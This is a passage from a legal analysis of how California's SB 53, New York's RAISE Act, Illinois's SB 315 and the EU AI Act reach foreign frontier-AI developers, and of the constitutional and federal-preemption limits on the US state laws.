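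Incident reports are a harder case. SB 53 covers any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models and does not limit this to incidents in California. If a foreign developer's model has some Californian users and contributes to a disaster in Brazil, the text requires the developer to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The disaster happened abroad, but a failure to report it would occur in California, and *Sullivan* does not settle which of these facts matters more.

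SB 53's subject and findings give little support for inferring that the law covers a company with no Californian staff, computers or users. Supporters of a wide reading can point out that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill Californians wherever its developer is, and that the legislature's findings refer to informing the government and the public about such risks. But the findings open with California's own AI companies and universities and never mention foreign developers.

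New York's courts apply a similar presumption. In *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), the state's highest court refused to apply New York antitrust law to an alleged conspiracy in the London insurance market, even though the plaintiff's New York branch claimed it was harmed. The RAISE Act gives a court stronger grounds for reaching conduct outside New York. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" partly in New York, which a company may have developed mostly elsewhere, so the legislature must have expected some of the relevant conduct to take place outside the state.

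Illinois may turn out to have the narrowest law for foreign developers, apart from registration. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a statute has no effect outside the state unless its express terms clearly show that intent. It then held that the Illinois consumer fraud law covered a transaction only if the relevant circumstances occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. If a developer in Hangzhou uploaded a model for worldwide download, few of the relevant circumstances would occur in Illinois.

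Some arguments favor a broader reach. The Illinois legislature included "in this State" in the registration section but not in the sections on frameworks and incidents, and courts often treat such differences as deliberate. *Avery* also concerned private claims over car repairs, while the AI law regulates companies and only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court thought it reasonable to infer that Illinois meant its biometric privacy law to protect people in Illinois even when some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. A state court could take the same view of a safety law. Still, *Avery* required a clear expression of intent for a law to apply outside Illinois, and leaving out "in this State" does not meet that requirement.

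### Four cases

The cases below involve a foreign laboratory that is a large frontier developer, trained its model abroad and has no US office. "Main duties" means every duty in New York's act except registration.

| Case | New York: main duties | New York: registration | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory sells hosted access to New Yorkers | Yes | Yes | Probably only if it also serves Californians | Probably only if it also serves people in Illinois |
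| It posts weights, and a New York firm downloads them | Very likely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| It posts weights under a licence forbidding use in the state | Yes on the wording, if someone there runs the model anyway | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| A stranger reposts the weights, and people in the state run them | Yes on the wording, but a court might disagree | No | Probably not | Probably not |

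**Hosted access.** A laboratory that sells hosted access to New Yorkers is itself deploying the model in the state, so both New York clauses apply, even if its servers are in Singapore. It has no obvious duties in California or Illinois if it has no users there, but an online service that accepts American customers will soon have users in both states.

It is less certain that a developer must register in New York if it sells through an intermediary. Suppose a laboratory sells access to its model only to a cloud company in Virginia, which resells it to New Yorkers. The main duties still apply, because someone has deployed the model in New York. But the laboratory could argue that it need not register because the cloud company deployed the model there.

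If a New York firm downloads a model's weights and runs the model on a machine in New York, the model is operating in the state, and the laboratory that released it has the main duties. If the firm rents computers in Ohio instead, New York has to argue that the model was "deployed" in the state. This is a good argument, because the laboratory made the model available and a third party in New York downloaded it.

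The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The definition supports this, since such companies have not trained a frontier model. New York therefore cannot apply the law to a local company in place of the foreign developer whose model it uses, though this may not hold if the company heavily modifies the model.

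Registration depends on whether the laboratory itself deployed the model partly in New York, and therefore on where an upload takes effect. The laboratory also had to publish its transparency report by the time it deployed the model, but the New York firm may have downloaded the weights six months after the upload. If the download brought the model into New York, the act did not yet apply when the laboratory released the model, and the text sets no deadline for reporting on a model that arrives later. The attorney general would presumably answer that the laboratory was making the model available to New Yorkers from the moment it uploaded the weights.

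On these facts, nobody in California or Illinois has downloaded anything. Those states could rely only on their residents having been free to download the model, which is a weak basis for overcoming a presumption. If the model were popular, Californians would soon download it, and the state would then have a better case. Its case would be stronger still if the laboratory also sold them support or hosted access.

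Developers already write licences that forbid use in particular places. Tencent's terms for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A laboratory could exclude New York in the same way while still letting anyone download the model.

The licence does not permit use in New York, but people there can still get the model. A court would find that the laboratory made the model available there if it takes "available" to mean obtainable in practice, but not if it looks at what the laboratory offered. New York's main duties may not depend on which reading the court adopts. If a New Yorker runs the model despite the licence, the model is operating in the state, and the scope clause has no exception for unauthorised use.

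The licence is much more useful against the registration rules, which depend on the laboratory's own conduct. It would also help in California and Illinois, as evidence that the laboratory did not target the state. Blocking downloads from addresses in the state would strengthen that evidence, even though users could bypass the block with a virtual private network. A laboratory that forbade use in New York but kept invoicing customers there would benefit little from its licence.

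A laboratory might have released a model's weights only to a few partners, or never released them at all, but someone else puts them online and people in New York run them. Read literally, the scope clause applies because the model is operating in New York, regardless of how it got there.

Because the stranger deployed the model, the laboratory would not have to produce the transparency report that is due when a frontier developer deploys one. It would not have to register either. It would still have to maintain a framework, report critical safety incidents and send the state its summaries of internal risks, all because of an act it did not commit and may have tried to prevent. The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but that right does not remove these duties.

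A court might avoid this result by reading the clause as Davis Wright Tremaine does, to require that the developer itself made the model available in New York. The court would have a constitutional reason to consider this reading. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the territorial clause could help protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits the burdens a state may place on commerce beyond its borders. The territorial clause would give less protection if someone unconnected to the developer could satisfy it by copying a file. But New York would want developers to report leaks of frontier models.

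New York can settle some of these questions without a lawsuit. Section 1429 lets the state's oversight office adopt rules to implement the act, and those rules could explain when a model is "operating" in the state or how the office will treat downloads that breach a licence. A court could still reject a rule that went beyond the statute. The California and Illinois acts give state agencies no comparable general power, so a foreign developer may have to wait for a court ruling or an amendment to learn whether those acts apply to it.

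## Constitutional and federal limits on US state laws

A state law whose wording covers a foreign developer can still fail in court, because the US Constitution limits what states may regulate. A developer could argue that the law burdens trade between states, that it compels speech, or that it intrudes on foreign trade and foreign policy, which belong to the federal government. Congress could also pass a statute that overrides the state laws, as the Trump administration has asked it to do.

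### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not obstruct such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call the implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts applying this rule almost always strike down state laws that treat out-of-state businesses worse than local ones. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly avoid this problem because they apply the same compute and revenue tests to a laboratory in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou. However, New York exempts only its own universities, so a Boston university that trained a frontier model would have duties that Columbia would not. A court could fix this by widening or removing the exemption, so the flaw would do little to help a commercial developer escape the whole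 act.

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona officials had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant in California, so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000, and the Supreme Court held that the benefit to the state's reputation did not justify that burden.

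Challengers have also claimed that a state may not regulate any conduct outside its borders. They relied on cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied brewers' prices there to their prices in neighbouring states. The Court wrote that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, even if the law does so only in practical effect. A broad reading of that rule would invalidate many state laws.

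The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law would change how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina built their barns. The producers conceded that California had not discriminated against them, but argued that a law with such large effects elsewhere was almost automatically invalid. All nine justices rejected this argument. The majority read *Healy* and similar cases as being about discrimination, and noted that companies that choose to sell in a state must normally follow its laws.

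The producers lost their *Pike* claim by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Three, including two of those four, thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, so developers can still invoke it against AI laws, but it is uncertain how a court would weigh their compliance costs against a lower risk of catastrophe.

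*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens an extraterritoriality challenge by a foreign laboratory that sells hosted access to Californians. The laboratory chose to sell there, and requiring it to write a safety framework at its head office in Hangzhou is no more extraterritorial than requiring a pork producer who sells in California to rebuild a barn in Iowa. But the Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. An Illinois takeover law faced that objection in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) because it could block an offer for shares even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois.

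Lower courts still use that distinction. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law that penalised drug makers for excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached Minnesotans. The manufacturers had often sold the drugs to wholesalers in other states, and the court held that Minnesota was controlling those sales. An open-weight developer is in a similar position if New York's RAISE Act covers it only because someone else brought a copy of its model into the state. New York could answer that Minnesota had dictated the terms of sales in other states, whereas the RAISE Act requires documents about a release but does not restrict the release itself.

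California's SB 53 has a different weakness because it does not specify where it applies. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that gave artists a royalty when a Californian resold their work, even if the sale took place in New York. The court struck down the part covering sales outside California and sent the challenge to the rest back to a smaller panel. A court could similarly limit SB 53 to developers with operations or customers in California. It could also do so without relying on the Constitution, by applying California's presumption against applying its laws outside the state.

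### Sorting users by state

Some lawyers think that improvements in technology have made state internet laws easier to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 blog essay, applies this idea to AI. The argument has four premises:

1. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending minors harmful sexual material online. Publishers could not tell New Yorkers from other readers, so obeying New York would have meant changing what everyone saw.
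2. Platforms can now locate users, check their identities and switch features off in a single state.
3. The Supreme Court has recognised the change. It refused in *Ross* to treat effects in other states as fatal, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites, noting how far the internet had developed since the 1990s.
4. AI companies already adapt their services to different countries' laws, so differing state laws do not force them to redesign a product for the whole nation.

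The essay concludes that a challenger would need concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively costly. Complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws would not be enough.

*Paxton* supports this less than the essay suggests, because it was a free-speech case about checking users' ages and the Court did not decide whether companies can sort users by state. *Pataki* also rested partly on the judge's view that the internet, like the railways, needs uniform national rules, and better geolocation does not fully resolve that concern. But *Pataki* was a single trial judge's decision, and *Ross* has since undermined much of its reasoning about effects in other states.

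The argument is convincing for hosted models because the developer can refuse requests from New York or show users there a different notice. Some users will disguise their location, but a state can accept reasonable efforts to comply.

The argument does not hold for downloadable weights, because a person in New Jersey can send a copy to a friend in Brooklyn without the developer knowing. An open-weight developer in 2026 therefore has much the same problem as the publishers in *Pataki*. Its position is arguably worse than that of the pork producers, who could stop selling to California, because it cannot withdraw from New York once the weights are public.

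Defenders of the state laws can reasonably reply that disclosure duties do not require a different product in each state. The publishers in *Pataki* would have had to remove material from the internet for everyone, whereas an open-weight developer can leave its model unchanged and publish one transparency report for all three states. Where the deadlines differ, it can follow the strictest, since an incident report sent within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Writing a report takes the same work however many copies have reached New York, so the developer's inability to count or stop them matters much less.

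Some duties go beyond disclosure. Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, which affects how they work everywhere, although they choose most of the content themselves. Registration fees and Illinois's yearly audit also cost more than posting a document. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, these burdens are probably too small to make the laws fail the *Pike* test. A law that required a particular safeguard inside the weights would be much easier to challenge in court. Everyone downloads the same file, so one state's rule would determine what people in the other forty-nine received, and two states could impose conflicting requirements.

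### Code, weights and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against the federal government and the states. In the 1990s, when the United States required a licence to export strong encryption, courts began considering whether that protection covers software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the program's source code was expression and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. *Bernstein* is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

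Protection for code has limits. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The federal appeals court for New York accepted that code is speech, but noted that it also makes a computer do something. The court held that the government could regulate that function if it had a substantial interest in doing so and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. It upheld an order to remove the program, and the decision still binds federal trial judges in New York.

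Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes a model's weights one by one or learns much by reading them. However, developers choose the training data and decide how a model should respond. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, argued in a complaint against Colorado that designing, training and fine-tuning a model is speech, like designing a video game or choosing what appears in a social media feed. Researchers also share weights so that others can study them, which resembles the exchange of ideas in *Junger*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing scheme for them include First Amendment safeguards.

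Whether model weights count as speech would matter most if a state banned their publication or required its permission first, because judges are especially suspicious of laws that stop speech before it happens. None of the three AI laws gives officials the power to refuse a release, but New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without registering. If weights are speech, a developer could argue that this requirement amounts to a licence to publish. The states would answer that registering requires only basic company details and a fee, and that officials do not judge the model.

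A duty to disclose raises the separate problem of compelled speech. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that tells a private party what to say, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient about commercial speech, such as product information. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. *Zauderer* (1985) set an even easier test for rules that require the disclosure of uncontroversial facts. Such a rule must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

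The closest test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI model to use, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. (PPC Land describes *Zauderer* as the stricter test, but *Central Hudson* is stricter.) Bernal found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

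xAI appealed. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, compared the required summaries to ingredient labels and asked the appeals court to use the *Zauderer* test. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, filed the same day, which argued that transparency laws loosen large companies' control over information about their systems. Both are advocacy, but the ingredient comparison fits much of SB 53's transparency report, which consists mostly of basic facts about the model.

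The comparison fits safety frameworks and risk assessments less well, because a developer has to judge how dangerous its model might be. The same appeals court has blocked two California laws that required companies to give opinions. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) required social media companies to explain how they handled categories such as hate speech. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise requires its opinion on whether its model's answers could help cause a disaster. California could reply that developers write the frameworks in their own words, and that tests for biological weapons risk are far less politically contested than definitions of hate speech. The state has the better argument on frameworks, though not an overwhelming one.

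California's defence of AB 2013 is harder to apply to free open-weight models. Bernal treated the law as commercial because it informs people in actual or potential transactions, but a laboratory that gives its weights away may have nothing to sell. Most large open-weight developers also sell hosted access, so the commercial label is easier to apply to them. A non-profit that only published weights could contest the label more easily.

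A foreign developer with no American subsidiary, such as a laboratory in Hangzhou, would also struggle to bring a speech claim of its own. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who wanted the developer's model might have a stronger claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a restriction on foreign political mail because it violated the rights of the Americans receiving it, and xAI cited the case on behalf of its own users. That argument could work against a ban on downloading foreign weights, if weights are speech, but it does little against a disclosure law, because users can still obtain the model.

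### Foreign commerce and foreign affairs

Courts protect foreign commerce more strongly than trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county taxed shipping containers that Japanese companies used only for international trade. The containers spent short periods in California, and Japan already taxed their full value. The Supreme Court held that a state tax on foreign commerce must not create a substantial risk of multiple taxation or prevent the federal government from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade. It ruled against the county because the tax did both.

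A Chinese laboratory could argue that it already answers to regulators in Beijing and Brussels, and that three American states are adding their own demands. But when two governments ask for similar safety documents, the developer can reuse most of the work, whereas the Japanese companies had to pay twice for the same thing. The "one voice" argument is stronger in principle, because relations with China over AI are plainly a national matter.

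The Court has since narrowed *Japan Line*. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies, although foreign governments had protested and federal officials had sided with them. The Court reasoned that Congress knew about the method and had not prohibited it, and that officials' policy statements did not have the force of law. A president's opposition to state AI laws is therefore probably not enough for a foreign developer to win a challenge based on *Japan Line*.

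*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the more worrying precedent for the states because it also involved a disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid benefits, California required insurers doing business there to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. But the president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that California's law was invalid because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy.

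SB 53 and the other two laws also require companies to disclose information about work done abroad. But the president had negotiated specific agreements on the insurance claims in *Garamendi*, and no comparable agreement covers safety reports from AI developers. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described *Garamendi* and similar cases as involving a narrow presidential power to settle legal claims with other countries. If the United States and China agreed to exchange information about AI incidents confidentially, a developer could argue that state reports undermined the arrangement. For now the argument is weak, especially as none of the three laws singles out a country. A state law that imposed extra duties only on Chinese developers would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

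### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which criticizes state AI laws that "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The order directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. It names none of the three safety laws, but opponents could argue that all three fit that description.

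In a June 2026 article for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reported how far the agencies had got.

| Step in the executive order | Responsible body | Position on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to sue states over AI laws | Justice Department | Created on 9 January |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | Overdue since 11 March |
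| Bar states with listed laws from some federal broadband money | Commerce Department | Overdue since 11 March |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | Federal Communications Commission | Waiting for the Commerce Department's list |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | Overdue since 11 March |

The order does not itself invalidate any state law. Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when Congress passes a statute or gives an agency the power to make overriding rules. The Justice Department can bring lawsuits but cannot supply the missing statute, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. A Federal Communications Commission standard for AI disclosures would be the most direct threat to SB 53, but the commission would first have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI models.

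The first case in which the federal government supported a company's challenge concerned a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. It objected that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever that person was. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) gives xAI's example of a healthcare company outside Colorado that uses Grok to help make a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan. In that example, the law would cover xAI even though the model was developed and the decision made outside Colorado.

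Colorado's law required the developer to be doing business in the state. New York's scope clause for frontier models has no such requirement, so it could cover an open-weight developer that Colorado's law would not have. But the clause requires the model itself to have a link to New York, so it would not apply just because a New Yorker visited an Ohio clinic that used the model.

A ruling on xAI's claim against the Colorado AI Act would have helped to settle how far a state AI law can reach, but the Justice Department did not argue that point when it joined the case on 24 April. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department relied only on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, arguing that the law both compelled and permitted discrimination. Its complaint did not mention effects on other states, and its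 press statement did not mention the new task force.

Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Colorado agreed to the pause and no judge ruled on the law's validity, so Jung overstates the episode by counting it as the task force's first win.

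Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. LawFuel reports that the pause also covers the replacement and that the case remains open. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

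No known lawsuit challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Jung mentions none in his survey of the federal campaign, though he wrote it before Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. xAI, the company most willing to sue states over AI laws, has challenged California's training-data law, AB 2013, but published a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until 1 January 2027, so challenges to them may still come. A developer would not have to be fined before suing. Judge Bernal let xAI challenge AB 2013 before any enforcement because California had not ruled out acting against the company.

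### Preemption by Congress

Congress could end most of these disputes by passing a law, but it has struggled to agree on one. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more limited proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would instead have federal duties much like those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day and the same $500 million revenue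 threshold. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. It also said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

According to Jung, states would keep their power over the deployment, distribution and use of AI systems. The line between development and distribution would be hard to draw for open weights. A framework for managing risk during training is clearly about development. But SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and uploading weights is a form of distribution. A state could argue that the reporting requirement still applied, although the sponsors evidently expected the federal act to replace it.

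A federal law would remove several of a foreign developer's best constitutional objections. The dormant Commerce Clause restrains only the states, and Congress has express power over foreign commerce. Congress could apply one set of duties to any developer whose model reached the United States, and the developer could no longer argue that its model had reached a different state from the one enforcing the law. But the draft immediately drew opposition from AI safety groups, which objected to its limits on state laws, and from a House Democratic commission on AI, which said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

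## How the EU and South Korea cover developers with no office there

The EU and South Korea have full power over their own foreign trade, so a foreign developer cannot argue, as it could in California or New York, that only a higher level of government may regulate it. Both AI laws also expressly cover foreign companies. The EU's law applies once someone supplies the developer's model on the European market. South Korea's applies if conduct abroad affects Korean users or the Korean market, which could cover much more.

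### The first supply on the EU market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. It defines placing on the market as making the model available in the EU for the first time, and making available as supplying it "for distribution or use" there in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays.

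A free model can still be part of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on product rules, supply is commercial only if it takes place in a business context, and the regularity of the supply and the supplier's intentions matter. A start-up that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid API is acting commercially. A hobbyist who posts one model probably is not, and a university may or may not be.

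In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives nine examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own machines and building it into a chatbot or mobile app. A developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is the model's provider. If a consortium has a model built for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

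The repository example refers to "direct download on the Union market", and a foreign laboratory might reply that its download page isn't aimed at Europe. EU law accepts a similar argument for ordinary goods. Under a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, an online offer reaches the EU market only if the seller targets users there, and it isn't enough that Europeans can open the website. The Commission wants its examples read in line with the Blue Guide, which uses the same test. The argument might help a laboratory that publishes only in Chinese and has no European customers, but it is much weaker for one that sells API access in euros. The repository example does not mention targeting, so the Commission will probably treat an ordinary public upload as placing the model on the EU market.

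Because only the first supply counts, it can be unclear which deadline applies to a model that its developer keeps improving. Under the guidelines, a developer's later training of its own model normally doesn't create a new model. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, just before the EU duties began, and later trained it further to build Kimi K2.5. Moonshot could argue that Kimi K2.5 is still the same model, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could answer that training on 15 trillion more tokens was a new large pre-training run, which it treats as the start of a new model.

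The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the clauses on scope, placing on the market and representatives as they were in 2024, according to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission has not replaced its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) either, and their download page offers only the original version of 18 July 2025.

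### A US laboratory, an Australian firm and a German clinic

Suppose a US laboratory licenses a model to a firm in Melbourne. The firm builds the model into note-taking software for doctors and sells the software to clinics in Germany. The laboratory has never sold anything in Europe.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is on the EU market as soon as the software is, and the laboratory is normally the model's provider. The Melbourne firm is the provider of the software, which is an AI system subject to separate rules. If the laboratory has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Melbourne firm becomes the provider of the model too.

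| Who receives the model from the laboratory | Has the laboratory excluded the EU? | Provider of the model under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A firm in Lisbon | No | The laboratory |
| A firm in Melbourne that sells its product in the EU | No | The laboratory |
| A firm in Melbourne that sells its product in the EU | Yes | The Melbourne firm |
| A firm in Melbourne that sells only in Australia | Either | Nobody |

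The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) says the exception applies when the laboratory has "clearly excluded such use". The guidelines are stricter, requiring the laboratory to exclude both distribution and use of its model on the EU market, including use inside other companies' products for that market.

The Melbourne firm would find it very hard to act as the provider, because it would need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data for a model it did not train. The records are in the United States, held by a laboratory that has just said it wants nothing to do with the EU. Unless the contract obliges the laboratory to help, the firm's realistic choices are to use another model or stop selling in Germany.

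The rule also fits the Act's wording poorly. By definition, a provider places the model on the market, but here the laboratory supplied it only in Australia. The fallback fits poorly for a different reason, which is that the Melbourne firm neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. Without a rule like this, a laboratory could avoid its duties by selling through a reseller in Singapore. That is a good reason for having the rule, but the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which might decide that only the legislature can add it.

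Under the guidelines, the laboratory can become a provider without knowing about the German clinics. If the Melbourne firm expands into Europe without telling anyone, the laboratory will not have taken any of the steps the Act requires beforehand. A careful laboratory will therefore use its contracts either to forbid sales in the EU or to require notice of them.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

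An open-weight developer doesn't negotiate contracts with the people who download its model, so it has to set its terms in the licence. The best-known attempt to keep a model out of the EU this way is Meta's. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. It used the same term for Llama 4 in April 2025, where it covered the whole release because every model was multimodal.

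Meta's term has an exception for end users of products that contain the models. The Melbourne firm could lawfully build its software on Llama 4 and sell it to German clinics, although a competitor in Lisbon could not. The term therefore excludes use by European developers but not all use of the model on the EU market. Under the Commission's rule, Meta would probably be the provider of Llama 4 once a product like the Melbourne firm's went on sale in the EU.

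Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models, which exclude the whole EU, come much closer to what the guidelines require. They forbid using or distributing the models, or using their outputs, outside the licensed territory. If the Melbourne firm built its product on one of those models and sold it in Germany, it would break the licence, and the Commission would have good grounds to treat the firm as the provider.

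The outcome is less clear if someone in Lyon simply downloads the Tencent model. The Commission's exception covers only models supplied outside the EU, so the answer depends on whether Tencent has supplied the model to someone inside it. Tencent could argue that making a model available means supplying it *for* distribution or use in the EU, and that it has forbidden both. The Commission could reply that the file is in a public repository and can be downloaded in Lyon just as it can in Boston.

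Tencent has the stronger argument as long as its conduct matches its licence. As with a licence that excludes New York, serving local customers would undermine the exclusion and blocking local downloads would strengthen it, though the guidelines do not require a block.

A developer that excludes Europeans would probably lose the EU's open-source exemptions. The Commission accepts a licence as free and open-source only if anyone interested can obtain the model, and it rejects user checks that unfairly discriminate by country of origin. If regulators then found that the model was on the EU market anyway, the developer would have to meet the full set of duties.

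### The authorised representative

Before placing a model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies. The two sign a written mandate, and the representative must give a copy on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The representative can be the developer's EU subsidiary, a law firm or a company that sells the service.

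Article 54 requires the mandate to give the representative four tasks:

- Check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, including the safety duties if the model has systemic risk.
- Keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, along with the developer's contact details.
- Give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, if the Office makes a reasoned request.
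- Cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, including when the model is part of another company's product.

The AI Office may contact the representative instead of, or as well as, the developer. The European Commission also lets representatives file documents for a developer, such as incident reports and notifications of models with systemic risk. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

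The first task is the hardest. For example, a small company in Dublin may have to check that a laboratory in Hangzhou has properly tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act requires the laboratory to enable its representative to do this, but the representative will still depend mostly on documents the laboratory wrote.

A representative that believes, or has reason to believe, that the developer is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. It can't ignore obvious warning signs to keep a client. But its resignation leaves the AI Office without a contact in the EU just when the developer may be in breach. The Act sets no deadline for finding a replacement. The developer clearly cannot place another model on the market until it has one, but the effect on models it has already released is less clear.

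The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so the AI Office cannot collect them from the representative. No one else in the EU can take the provider's place, because the Act gives duties to importers and distributors of AI systems but has no such roles for a model on its own.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

Two clauses of the EU AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

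A laboratory in Hangzhou that trains a very dangerous model but only studies it therefore has no duties under the EU Act. But the three US state laws can impose duties from the start of training if the developer has a sufficient connection to the state.

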